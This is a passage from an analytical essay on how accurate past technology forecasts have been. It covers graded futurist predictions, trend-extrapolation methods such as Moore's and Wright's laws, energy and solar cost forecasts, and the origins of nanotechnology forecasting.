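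A firmer pattern is that all three men predicted technological capabilities better than anything involving the economy or culture. Outside pure technology, their hit rates fall to 32% for Asimov, 40% for Clarke and 19% for Heinlein.

### Wikipedia's futurists

Luu wanted to know which prediction methods deserve trust. To avoid choosing the futurists himself, he used Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and looked at those whose predictions were old enough to check. Several were almost impossible to score. The predictions of Alvin Toffler (*Future Shock*) and John Naisbitt (*Megatrends*) were mostly too vague. Those of Jacque Fresco and Gerard O'Neill were mostly about times that have not arrived, and Luu found none correct among the few whose dates had passed.

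Only three people made enough checkable claims for Luu to calculate an accuracy rate: the inventor Ray Kurzweil (7%), the physicist Michio Kaku (3%) and the business author Patrick Dixon (10%). Luu graded claims as written, so a sentence that joined two developments with "and" counted as correct only if both had happened. He did not grade statements that something "may" happen, because nothing could prove them wrong. Kaku's figure covers only the first part of one book, *Visions* (1997), which Luu stopped reading partway through.

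None of the futurists on the list had been successful, so Luu added some people he remembered as good predictors for comparison. He gave the programmer Steve Yegge 4.5 out of 9 for predictions about the software industry published in 2004. The economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his settled bets. Luu also read internal memos that Bill Gates, Nathan Myhrvold and other Microsoft executives wrote in the 1990s, and thought the executives had foreseen the importance of the internet and the web browser with uncanny accuracy.

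Luu conceded that choosing people from memory is not an independent method and could introduce several biases. The obvious one is survivorship bias, since people remember the predictors who turned out right. He thought this risk was small in Yegge's case, because Yegge had gone on being right after Luu first noticed him. But the groups also differ in other ways. Yegge mostly looked five to ten years ahead, whereas many of Kurzweil's predictions looked twenty years ahead. Caplan waited until someone made a rash claim and then bet against it, which wins bets but seldom produces predictions about what the future will contain. The Microsoft memos had no clear timelines, so Luu judged them by their general picture of the future. He was not as lenient with Kurzweil or Kaku, and a strict reading of the memos might have left little to score.

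### Kurzweil from 86% to 7%

Kurzweil's record best shows how the scoring rule affects the result, because so many people have graded it. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described the world of 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and three wrong. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if the development was only a few years away, which he thought close enough because he had made the book's predictions by decade. The entirely and essentially correct predictions together make up 86% of the total.

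Kurzweil told Fortune (2017) that 86% of the predictions were correct and 78% were correct to the year, and he named self-driving cars by 2009 as a miss. AI for Good, a United Nations platform, gives a higher figure for exact timing, quoting him as saying that 86% were correct "to the year". In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, a professional futurist called Kurzweil's count essentially sound and reported that his own forecasts from the 1990s about 2025 had scored 88% in the same two categories.

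People who grade their own predictions have reasons to be generous. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* pointed out that a group of enterprises depended on the credibility of Kurzweil's vision. Among them was Singularity University, which charged $15,000 for a nine-day course on exponentially advancing technologies.

Outside graders were much harsher. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), the researcher Stuart Armstrong divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide". In 2020 he repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019, using 105 statements and 34 volunteers. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the result as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

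| Graders | Predictions | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | His own judgment, allowing a few years' delay | 86% correct or essentially correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | Share of all ratings given | 42% at least weakly true, 46% at least weakly false |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 for 2009 | Share of all ratings given | 30% and 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | Share of all ratings given | 24% and 67% |
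| Luu | 59 for dates from 1985 to 2019 | True as written | 7% |

The 86% and the 7% come from different sets of predictions. Luu graded a Wikipedia list of predictions from several of Kurzweil's books, a list that Peter Diamandis, co-founder of Singularity University, had cited as evidence for the 86%. Armstrong's volunteers provide a better comparison with Kurzweil's count because they graded predictions from the same book for the same year, and their accuracy figure was half of his or less.

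Luu also rejected Armstrong's percentages for 2019. They are shares of individual ratings, so "12% true" does not mean 12% of the predictions came true, although Slashdot and Karnofsky reported the figures that way. When Luu averaged the ratings for each statement and rounded to the nearest point on the scale, only three of the 105 came out as "true". Luu is right about what the percentages mean, but calling them nonsensical was too strong. Twenty-four of the 34 volunteers rated every statement, and leaving out the four who skipped around did not change the results.

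His own method also has a bias, because averaging pulls scores towards the middle of the scale. If 70% of judges call a statement true and 30% call it false, it averages 2.2 and counts as only "weakly true". Averaging also hides failures. Although 52% of the ratings were "false", only 32 of the 105 statements averaged 4.5 or worse. By either measure, Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did badly, and considerably worse than his predictions for 2009.

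His objection is stronger for the 2009 exercise. Armstrong's volunteers supplied only about three ratings per statement, and they chose which ones to rate.

### The same prediction under different rules

Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 there would be computer displays that project images directly onto the eyes. When a critic called this false, Kurzweil replied that he had never said such displays would be common, and that a US Army brigade had used them for several years. Luu marked a similar prediction, about displays built into eyeglasses, as wrong. He reasoned that pilots already had head-mounted displays in 1999, so use by a few specialists ten years later could not make the prediction a success. Whether anything had changed since the forecast, as Luu asked, is a fairer test of foresight than whether the technology existed, which was Kurzweil's defence.

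Kurzweil and Luu interpreted ordinary words differently when they graded predictions about very small computers. Kurzweil had predicted that people would commonly have personal computers embedded in clothing and jewellery. He scored this as correct because people carried smartphones in their pockets and wore music players on their belts or as pins. Most readers in 1999 would have taken "embedded in clothing" to mean more than "in a pocket". Luu graded a similar prediction, that people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. He marked the whole prediction wrong because he accepted only the books.

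Whether Kurzweil's prediction of translating telephones came true depends on how well they had to work. Kurzweil showed a prototype in 2008 and admitted that nobody could buy one in early June 2009, but by that December several companies were selling translation apps for smartphones. Luu graded a version of the prediction from an earlier book and marked it wrong, judging the technology of 2010 close to useless for conversation.

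Graders also have to decide where one prediction stops and the next begins. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers graded these as two predictions, the first false and the second true. That gives a hit rate of 50%, although the only correct prediction was that local roads would mostly stay conventional. If the two were graded as a single prediction, it would be false.

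Splitting a prediction into separate statements can also count one failure several times. The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five of the statements for 2019. They rated all five false, and all five came from Kurzweil's expectation that virtual reality would soon be convincing to sight and touch.

People grade the same predictions differently. Before recruiting anyone, Armstrong graded ten of the 2009 predictions himself and found five at least partly true. A reader scored the same ten at 10–20% because he required every part of a prediction to hold, while Armstrong gave credit if most of it did.

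Armstrong nevertheless called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who was very bad at assessing himself, and said that even 30% was much better than chance. When readers asked what accuracy chance would give, he answered that the predictions were too varied to work it out. One reader remembered noting in the margins, as a teenager soon after the book came out, whether each prediction seemed right, and similar notes from a few hundred readers would have made a good baseline.

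### Arguments over Arb's rulings

Arb paid people who found mistakes in its data, and readers of Karnofsky's article soon began reporting possible ones. One reader questioned the score for Heinlein's 1949 prediction that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb had marked it wrong, although Sputnik flew in 1957 and Yuri Gagarin in 1961. Arb's data collector explained that the surrounding passage was about an elderly aunt retiring to the Moon, so Heinlein must have meant travel for ordinary people. The reader looked up the passage and largely accepted the point.

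The same reader found an error in Heinlein's favour. Arb had given Heinlein credit for predicting that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent, apparently because autopilots exist. The reader thought the prediction was a clear miss. Arb changed the mark to "ambiguous" and paid the reader. Another reader asked why Asimov had expected permanent cities in space by 2000. Arb decided that the passage gave no such date and reclassified the prediction as unresolved, which removed a miss from Asimov's record.

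Some of these corrections would raise a hit rate and others would lower it, but none would change it much. Luu objected more broadly that much of what Arb scored was not a prediction. One passage that Arb counted as right was a series of questions about what computers might do to professional sport. Another was a statement that the computer's power to foster creativity "may well" be used to the full.

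Arb's file on Clarke has similar cases. Arb credits him with a warning that people should start worrying about the values of military robots, beside the comment "almost too vague to mean anything". It also counts his claim that the future will be fun. Arb drew at least five separate predictions from one sentence about the jobs that the descendants of factory robots would do, and marked four of them right. But it also marked Clarke wrong for a scene he imagined in which a character began "antideath hormone therapy" in 2002, which he may never have meant as a forecast.

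Luu also objected to leaving near misses out of the percentages, since they are still wrong predictions. If every prediction in the "ambiguous or near miss" group counts as a failure, Asimov falls to 35%, Clarke to 40% and Heinlein to 28%. Luu accepted that even on a stricter count the three would do considerably better than the futurists he had scored himself. He and Karnofsky therefore disagree less than the headline figures suggest, and part of the remaining disagreement comes from their choice of different futurists to examine.

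Karnofsky may have unintentionally selected for accuracy, in part, by choosing the "Big Three". As one of his readers pointed out, science fiction writers whose futures soon looked ridiculous may be less likely to end up in that group.

### Scoring with language models

Grading hundreds of old predictions by hand is slow, which is one reason the samples are few. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer of the organisation Sage had two OpenAI language models, GPT-4o and o1, pick out the predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov and mark them by Arb's rules. GPT-4o found from 6 to 17 predictions in the same article on different runs, while o1 was steadier, finding 12 to 17. In a typical run, the model found 10 of Arb's 14 predictions and gave 7 of them the same mark as Arb did.

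Spicer thought the model had skipped two of the four missing predictions because they were about birth rates rather than technology, and had merged the other two with similar claims about space. The agreement on marks is less impressive than it looks, because he had adjusted his instructions to bring the model's generally harsher scores closer to Arb's. Models have improved greatly since, so finding the predictions is probably no longer the hard part. But a model will reproduce Arb's leniency or Luu's severity, depending on whose rules it is told to follow. The useful experiment would be to apply both sets of rules to the same large collection of texts.

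Someone also has to choose whose texts to score. When the project's organisers asked for suggestions in *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see*, one person admitted he was tempted to name a critic of AI progress only because he wanted to see someone he disagreed with look bad.

### Which habits went with better predictions?

Karnofsky and Luu drew opposite lessons about forecasts of AI, but both think that past futurists were far too sure of themselves. Karnofsky argues that overconfidence and inaccuracy are separate faults. Someone who gets 45% of bold predictions right has done something useful, and looks foolish only for having claimed 90%. Both also expect people who study a subject and weigh the evidence to do better than people who guess. Luu adds that putting a probability on a guess does not improve it.

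The habit Luu blames most is applying one big idea to everything. Kurzweil's idea was that progress accelerates. In 2001 he claimed that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and predicted that within ten years it would be adding more than a year annually. Luu found that the American figure was about 0.2 years. Dixon saw that telephone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005. He was roughly right about the price trend but misjudged what people would want.

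The better predictors in Luu's account knew their field in detail and reviewed their mistakes. Microsoft's executives wrote frankly about products they had misjudged. After seeing Luu's review of his predictions, Yegge said people had been a little too generous to him. This candour contrasts sharply with Kurzweil's defence of computers in pockets.

This advice is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Luu already believed that Yegge and Gates were good predictors when he looked for what they had in common, and he had percentages for only three futurists to compare them with. He also gives the counterexample of Steve Ballmer, who ran Microsoft after Gates and had equally good information, but said there was no chance that the iPhone would win significant market share. Expertise also didn't help with the 25-year forecasts about borders that Tetlock and colleagues scored.

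Arb's larger sample does not settle the question either. If the predictions were independent, a gap as wide as the one between Asimov's 44% and Heinlein's 32% would appear by luck about one time in six. On the difficult predictions, Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Heinlein 1 of 17, and under the same assumption a gap that wide would appear by luck roughly one time in a hundred. But many of Heinlein's failures came from a single belief, that people would soon be travelling widely in space, so his 16 misses on the difficult predictions count as fewer than 16 independent mistakes. Even if Asimov was the better forecaster, a comparison of three writers cannot show which of his habits made him so.

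## Which technologies and methods have been forecast well?

The accuracy of forecasts has depended more clearly on their subject than on who made them. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, sorted the 100 innovations from *The Year 2000* into nine fields. Forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% correct, compared with below about 50% in every other field.

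Kott and Perconti found a similar gap in forecasts made about thirty years later. The 38 statements about gathering, processing or disrupting information averaged a score of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for the 43 about weapons, vehicles and protection.

| Military technology | Average mark |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
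| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons for visible targets | 0.50 |

The gap between information and physical forecasts is unlikely to be due to luck. If a mark of 0.5 counts as a success, 36 of the 38 information forecasts succeeded, compared with 30 of the 43 physical ones. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 200 tries. The gap is smaller if 0.5 counts as a failure, with 32 information forecasts and 27 physical ones succeeding, and would then occur by chance about once in 30 tries.

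The two groups overlap, though. The most accurate of the physical categories, weapons for targets out of sight, depends largely on electronics. It includes missiles with their own radar, mines triggered over a network, and drones carrying laser designators. Forecasters had more trouble with new ways of doing physical damage. A book from 2000 ruled out laser weapons and electromagnetic guns on ground vehicles and aircraft by 2020, while a novel from 1991 put both on aircraft.

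### Why was computing easier?

Albright attributes the success of the computing and communication forecasts to trends that were already visible. By 1967 both technologies had been getting cheaper and more capable for years, and a forecaster only had to assume that this would continue.

Steady trends are common outside computing too. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected cost records for 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy equipment and beer, in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They found that costs generally fell at a roughly constant percentage rate. Costs fell unusually fast in computing. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) used a similar collection and found that the cost of a transistor fell by an average of about 39% a year, while the costs of most of the chemicals fell by 2% to 10% a year.

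A forecaster's mistakes matter less when a technology improves quickly. Suppose someone predicts when a component will be cheap enough for a new product, but misjudges the necessary price by a factor of ten. The forecast will be off by less than five years if the price falls by 39% a year, but by more than thirty if it falls by 7%. Rapid improvement also creates new products, which slow improvement seldom does. Over twenty years, transistors at the faster rate become about 22,000 times cheaper, whereas a plastic whose cost falls by 7% a year becomes about four times cheaper and keeps mostly the same uses.

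*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) supports this account. Funk looked up the markets for 40 "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's *Technology Review* had picked between 2001 and 2005. Seven were too vague to match to a market. Of the rest, only four had sales above $10 billion by about 2015: data mining, smart power grids, biometrics and distributed storage. All four had benefited from cheaper electronics or a faster internet. The same was true of eight other markets above $10 billion that the magazine missed, including smartphones and cloud computing.

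Some electronics picks, including quantum wires and "universal memory", had among the smallest markets. These were new devices with no record of improvement, while smartphones combined parts that had been getting cheaper for decades. Funk arrived at this explanation after seeing which products had succeeded, so it still needs to be tested on new forecasts. Judging picks by their 2015 sales also penalizes technologies that take longer to succeed. Natural language processing, a 2001 pick, had a market of only $1–5 billion by 2015, but it now underlies AI chatbots.

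Short product cycles probably helped as well, because a phone maker can try again within a year or two. Kott and Perconti note that a major American weapons programme commonly takes about two decades from concept to first operation, and the underlying science can take another ten years. Developers therefore had time for roughly one attempt at a weapon forecast in 1996 for 2020, so a single cancelled programme could make the forecast wrong.

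Physical and legal limits are a plausible explanation too, but the evidence is anecdotal. Among the failed forecasts in *The Year 2000*, human hibernation faces biological obstacles and mining with nuclear explosives faces political ones. Nobody has taken a large set of forecasts and compared the results of those that faced such limits with the rest.

Kott and Perconti's lenient scoring rule may explain some of the gap, because it was probably easiest to satisfy for sensors and software with large civilian markets. The information group may also have contained more safe predictions.

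### Comparing the methods

Mullins also sorted forecasts by the method behind them. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

| Method | Successes | Hit rate | Source documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending measured trends | 38 of 80 | 48% | 3 |
| Judging trends qualitatively | 15 of 37 | 41% | 1 |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% | 5 |
| Scenarios and gaming | 40 of 133 | 30% | 4 |
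| Expert opinion | 10 of 61 | 16% | 2 |

By Mullins's test, a gap as wide as the one between measured trends and expert opinion would occur by chance about once in 10,000 tries. The test treats each forecast as an independent trial of its method, but 60 of the 61 expert forecasts come from Gordon and Helmer's 1964 report, so the bottom row is in effect that report's hit rate under the ±30% rule. The report's panels also had harder questions, such as when there would be Moon bases and drugs that change personality, whereas half of the measured-trend forecasts came from a United Nations report on urban and rural population, which changes slowly.

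Accuracy varied more among the three documents that extended measured trends than it did between forecasting methods. In NASA's *Outlook for Space*, 19 of 28 forecasts were correct (68%), compared with 17 of 40 (43%) in the United Nations report and 2 of 10 (20%) in a report on world agriculture. Without the NASA report, the hit rate for measured trends falls to 37%, about the same as for models.

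For events that eventually happened, the experts' dates were off by ten years on average and the trend forecasters' by a little over five. The comparison isn't a fair test, because the two methods were given different questions. A later study of energy costs gave both the same questions.

### How trend extrapolation works

To extend a trend, forecasters start with a quantity that people have measured the same way for years, such as the inflation-adjusted cost of a watt of solar capacity. They take the logarithm of each year's figure, which turns a constant percentage change into a straight line, then estimate the slope and extend the line.

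One version is known as Moore's law, after Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Applied to the cost *C* of any technology, it says that cost changes exponentially with time *t*:

$$C(t) = C_0\,e^{\mu t}$$

Here *C*₀ is the starting cost and *μ* is the slope of the line, called the drift, which is negative when costs are falling. A drift of −0.10 means costs fall 9.5% a year, usually rounded to 10%.

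The other version is older. In 1936 Theodore Wright, studying aircraft manufacture, proposed that cost depends on how many units the industry has made so far, rather than on the date:

$$C = a\,x^{-b}$$

In Wright's law, *x* is cumulative output, *a* is the cost of the first unit, and *b* sets how fast costs fall. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, then 2^(−b) = 0.8 and *b* is about 0.32. A product that costs $100 will then cost $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and about $11 after ten, when cumulative output has grown roughly a thousandfold.

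The usual explanation for Wright's law is that manufacturers learn by doing. If that is right, a government can make a technology cheaper by buying a lot of it early, whereas under Moore's law costs fall on schedule whatever anyone buys. Past data seldom settle which is true, because output has usually grown exponentially too. Suppose that cumulative output is *x* = *x*₀e^(gt), where *g* is its growth rate. Putting this into Wright's law gives

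$$C = a\,x_0^{-b}\,e^{-bgt}$$

which is Moore's law with a drift of −*bg*. With *b* = 0.32 and output growing by 40% a year (*g* = 0.34), costs fall by about 10% a year, and the two laws make the same forecast.

Nagy and colleagues tested both laws and four other formulas by hindcasting. They picked a past date, fitted each formula only to the data available by then, and compared its forecasts of later costs with the actual costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between the remaining formulas, so the choice of formula matters much less to a planner than whether the technology's costs have been steady.

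*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a later comparison, again found that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, and that the two laws usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. Agreement between them therefore gives a forecaster little extra assurance.

### How wrong is a trend likely to be?

Farmer and Lafond worked out how large the errors should be. They assumed that the logarithm of cost moves each year by the drift plus a random shock, and that the shocks have a standard deviation of *K*. Shocks add up, so after *τ* years they contribute *K*²*τ* to the variance of the forecast error. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from *m* past years. That estimate has a variance of *K*²/*m*, and extending it for *τ* years multiplies the variance by *τ*². The total is

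$$\text{variance of the error in log cost} = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

Solar panels had a drift of about −0.10 and a *K* of about 0.15. With 20 years of past data and a horizon of 20 years, the variance is 0.15² × (20 + 20) = 0.9, so the standard deviation is 0.95. The central forecast is e^(−2), or 14% of today's cost. The range within one standard deviation is e^(−2.95) to e^(−1.05), or 5% to 35% of today's cost. If the assumptions hold, about two-thirds of outcomes should fall inside that range.

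Farmer and Lafond made more than 6,000 hindcasts for 53 technologies, and the squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts. One reason is that good and bad years tend to come in runs, so the shocks cancel out more slowly than independent shocks would. A version of the formula that allows for this fitted the errors well. It gives the wider ranges in the last column for the same example.

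| Horizon | Central cost, as a share of today's | Range, simple formula | Range, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 61% | 42–88% | 37–99% |
| 10 years | 37% | 21–66% | 17–80% |
| 20 years | 14% | 5–35% | 4–49% |

The forecast range is wide, from 4% to 49% of today's price, but it is still useful. A power company can conclude that solar panels will very probably be much cheaper in twenty years, and that it should not sign a contract that only pays off if they cost exactly 14% of today's price.

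Even the corrected range may be too narrow for a technology picked before anyone knows whether it will improve. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, petrol and maize. They chose which to drop using the full record, which a forecaster in the past would not have had. Beyond eleven years ahead, costs also tended to fall more slowly than forecast, although few of the records were long enough to test this well.

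### Experts against trends in energy

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared experts' forecasts of what six energy technologies would cost in 2019 with forecasts of the same costs from versions of Moore's and Wright's laws. They checked both against the actual figures, a comparison that Mullins's data could not provide.

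The formulas' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the formulas' central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. Both methods were too pessimistic, with central forecasts above the actual cost in five cases out of six. However, the longest horizon was ten years, and the six technologies shared the same decade of supportive policy, so they amount to fewer than six independent tests. The researchers warned against concluding that formulas beat experts in general.

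Still, the experts' narrow ranges fit a wider pattern. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, report that reviews of past forecasts often find experts seriously overconfident, because the true value falls outside their range too often. Social pressure may explain some of the pessimism about costs. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz, for *Is solar power getting cheaper*, that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in costs in ten years, even though solar costs have fallen that fast.

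Large computer models of the energy system underestimated how fast solar costs would fall, because their builders supplied cost assumptions that were too pessimistic. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* reports that the assumed fall was 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, while the actual fall was about 15% a year. Over the decade, those rates amount to falls of 23% and 80%. Extending the long-run trend of 10% a year would have given a forecast of about 65%, which is still too low but much closer.

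Forecasts for batteries missed by more. Experts' forecasts for electric trucks put battery packs at about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) reports that the market reached that price in 2024. It instead uses Wright's law, with the price falling 28% each time output doubles, and forecasts $27 in 2050. But the price would reach $27 after only four more doublings, which would take about six years at the 60% annual growth in production that the paper also reports. The 2050 figure therefore depends on growth slowing sharply at some point, and Wright's law does not predict when.

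Forecasts from a simple experience curve also depend on what counts as experience. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) found that forecasts for electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, differed materially depending on whether experience in one region, or with one design, counted for the others. This was true even when the fall in cost per doubling of experience was the same.

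A new technology may have no trend to extend, so forecasters have to ask experts. Experts seem to do better on questions about engineering than about price. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method developed by Sievert and colleagues in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customising. The forecaster then takes a rate of cost decline from existing technologies with similar ratings. In a test on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the method's ranges overlapped with 83–100% of actual costs.

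### Solar installations up to 2026

Predicting how much solar power people would install proved harder than predicting its cost. The best-known forecasts come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments and publishes the annual *World Energy Outlook*. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland reviewed every edition from 1993 to 2022. They report in pv magazine that the IEA projected total energy demand fairly accurately but put the growth of solar power far too low.

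Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the error recurred. The agency's main scenario held annual installations at about their current level. When installations grew, the next edition started from the new, higher figure and again showed almost no growth. Commercial forecasts were also too low. According to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie forecast in 2019 that annual installations would peak at 120–125 gigawatts (GW) through 2024, but the industry passed that level in 2020.

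The IEA's scenarios are not all forecasts, because they describe what would follow from stated policies or goals. But even its most ambitious scenario in 2022, a path to net-zero emissions by 2050, had annual solar installations peaking at 657 GW in 2040. The world installed about that much in 2025. The IEA counted 605 GW, as reported in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), and the industry group SolarPower Europe counted 664 GW.

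Forecasters then went from underestimating solar installations to overestimating them. Early in 2025 the research firm BloombergNEF expected 753 GW of installations in 2026. By December 2025 it had cut the figure to 649 GW, and its latest estimate is 584 GW, about 11% less than in 2025 (pv magazine, *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026*, 2026). The main cause is a policy change in China, which accounted for 57% of installations in 2025. RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established* reports that SolarPower Europe also expects a fall in 2026, the first in more than 20 years, after growth of 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025.

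The IEA again forecasts a nearly flat solar market. It expects about 3,600 GW of new capacity from 2026 to 2031, according to Solarserver's *IEA erwartet Zubau der Photovoltaik bis 2031 um 3.600 Gigawatt* (2026), an average of 600 GW a year. The LUT researchers expect the market to reach 1,000 GW a year by 2030 at the latest, which would now require growth of about 70% in four years. The growth that made the IEA's earlier flat forecasts wrong has stopped for now, so its long record of such errors is not enough reason to dismiss this one.

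### Trends that broke

The error formula assumes that the drift stays the same, but sometimes it changes abruptly, as in the classic case of air travel. The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 200 miles an hour and the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, at nearly 600. Airliners still fly at about the speed of the 707. If speeds had gone on tripling every 22 years, they would have reached 1,800 miles an hour by 1980 and more than 5,000 by 2002.

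Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 of the aircraft entered airline service. They burned a lot of fuel per passenger, and their sonic booms kept them from flying at full speed over most land. A forecast that supersonic travel would become common would have been right about the technology but wrong about its adoption. Airlines wanted cheaper seats more than shorter flights, so manufacturers kept improving fuel efficiency instead of speed.

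Processor clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes per second, also stopped following its earlier trend. Intel's fastest desktop processors went from 60 million steps a second (60 megahertz) in 1993 to 3 billion (3 gigahertz) in 2002, a rise of about 50% a year. Extending that trend for another twenty years gives roughly 10,000 gigahertz in 2022, but the fastest desktop chips that year ran at just under 6 gigahertz.

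Farmer and Lafond's simple formula would not have predicted an error this large. With ten years of data and the year-to-year noise they measured for transistor costs, it gives such a forecast a one-standard-deviation range of a factor of about six either way. The actual error was a factor of about 1,700. Clock speeds had risen because engineers could lower a chip's voltage as its transistors shrank, which kept the heat under control. In the mid-2000s they could no longer lower the voltage much further, and faster chips ran too hot.

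The number of transistors on a chip kept growing, and designers used the extra ones to put several processors on one chip. A forecaster who extrapolated both trends in 2002 would therefore have been right about transistor counts and badly wrong about clock speeds, even though the trends came from the same chips and looked equally solid. An engineer who understood the heat problem had a better chance of knowing which trend would continue than anyone looking only at the two curves.

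Nuclear power is a different sort of failure, because the improvement forecasters expected hardly appeared. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells were first put to practical use two years later, on a satellite. Farmer and Lafond report that by 2013 solar modules had become about 2,330 times cheaper after inflation, while the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States had varied widely but generally doubled or tripled.

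Solar manufacturers make millions of nearly identical panels, whereas a nuclear plant is a huge project that takes years to build and must satisfy safety regulators. That difference probably explains much of the contrast, though cost records alone are not enough to separate the effect of regulation from that of size and complexity. For several decades, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three. Forecasters could have seen from finished plants that costs were not falling, and simply extrapolating from those costs would have been more accurate than their own estimates.

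## What happened to the nanotechnology forecast?

The boldest forecasts about nanotechnology concern factories that would assemble products molecule by molecule. Since the 1980s, advocates have expected these factories, often within about twenty years, and the earliest of their dates passed in the 2000s. Nobody has built one, so forecasters have no working example to study, unlike forecasters of nuclear costs, who could look at finished plants. The chief advocate has since changed the design, and most scientists now use the word "nanotechnology" for something else, but other writers still repeat the original vision.

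### Feynman's talk and its late fame

Histories of nanotechnology usually begin with a talk that the physicist Richard Feynman gave to the American Physical Society on 29 December 1959. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960), he asked what the laws of physics would allow if people could control matter on a very small scale. He calculated that the whole Encyclopaedia Britannica would fit on the head of a pin if its print were shrunk 25,000 times, which would leave about 1,000 atoms in each printed dot. Encoded at roughly 100 atoms per bit, all the world's books would fit in a barely visible speck of dust.

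To build small machines, Feynman suggested starting with remote-controlled mechanical hands. The operator would use them to make a set a quarter of the size, use those to make a smaller set, and so on. Making ten copies at each stage would eventually give "a billion tiny factories" working at once. He also passed on a friend's idea of a mechanical surgeon that a patient could swallow.

Feynman asked only near the end of his 1959 talk whether people might arrange individual atoms as they wished, "in the great future". He thought physics allowed it but gave no date. He expected tiny parts to stick together, so that handling them would be like trying to put down a glass with hands covered in molasses. He also expected that by the time physicists could build any molecule atom by atom, chemists would have learned to make it themselves, so the method would be useless to them.

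The easiest part of the talk to check is its pair of $1,000 prizes, which Feynman expected someone to win before long. William McLellan, an engineer, won the prize for a tiny electric motor within a year, using ordinary tools. The other, for shrinking a book page by a factor of 25,000, went unclaimed for 26 years, according to Engineering & Science's *Tiny Tale Gets Grand* (1986). The winners, at Stanford, used an electron beam to write the first page of *A Tale of Two Cities*.

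Toumey's *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology* (2008) describes a 1983 follow-up talk in which Feynman doubted that the shrinking hands were a sensible technique and called his forecast of very small machines a "misguided prediction". He still thought people could make tiny motors by the thousand with the technology of the day.

Few scientists had noticed the 1959 talk that politicians and popular writers later credited with starting nanotechnology. Toumey (2005), in *Apostolic Succession*, found three citations of it in scientific journals in the 1960s and four in the 1970s. The yearly count first reached ten in 1992. One early paper that cited the talk dismissed the idea of storing data in single atoms as "completely vacuous so far as the real world is concerned".

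Citation counts miss people who read something without citing it, so Toumey also asked the scientists. Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer invented the scanning tunnelling microscope, which senses individual atoms with a very fine tip. Both said the talk had not influenced them, as did Calvin Quate, who helped develop a related instrument. Don Eigler of IBM, who used a scanning tunnelling microscope in 1989 to spell the company's name in 35 xenon atoms, had read the talk years earlier but said it had not affected the technical side of his work.

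Toumey credits much of the rediscovery of Feynman's talk to Eric Drexler, who became the best-known advocate of nanotechnology, though Drexler had developed his own ideas before he came across a mention of it. The talk was still useful to him because when critics called nanotechnology science fiction, its supporters could answer that a Nobel laureate had found nothing in physics against it. In January 2000, President Clinton quoted Feynman when he announced a national research programme.

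### What Drexler proposed

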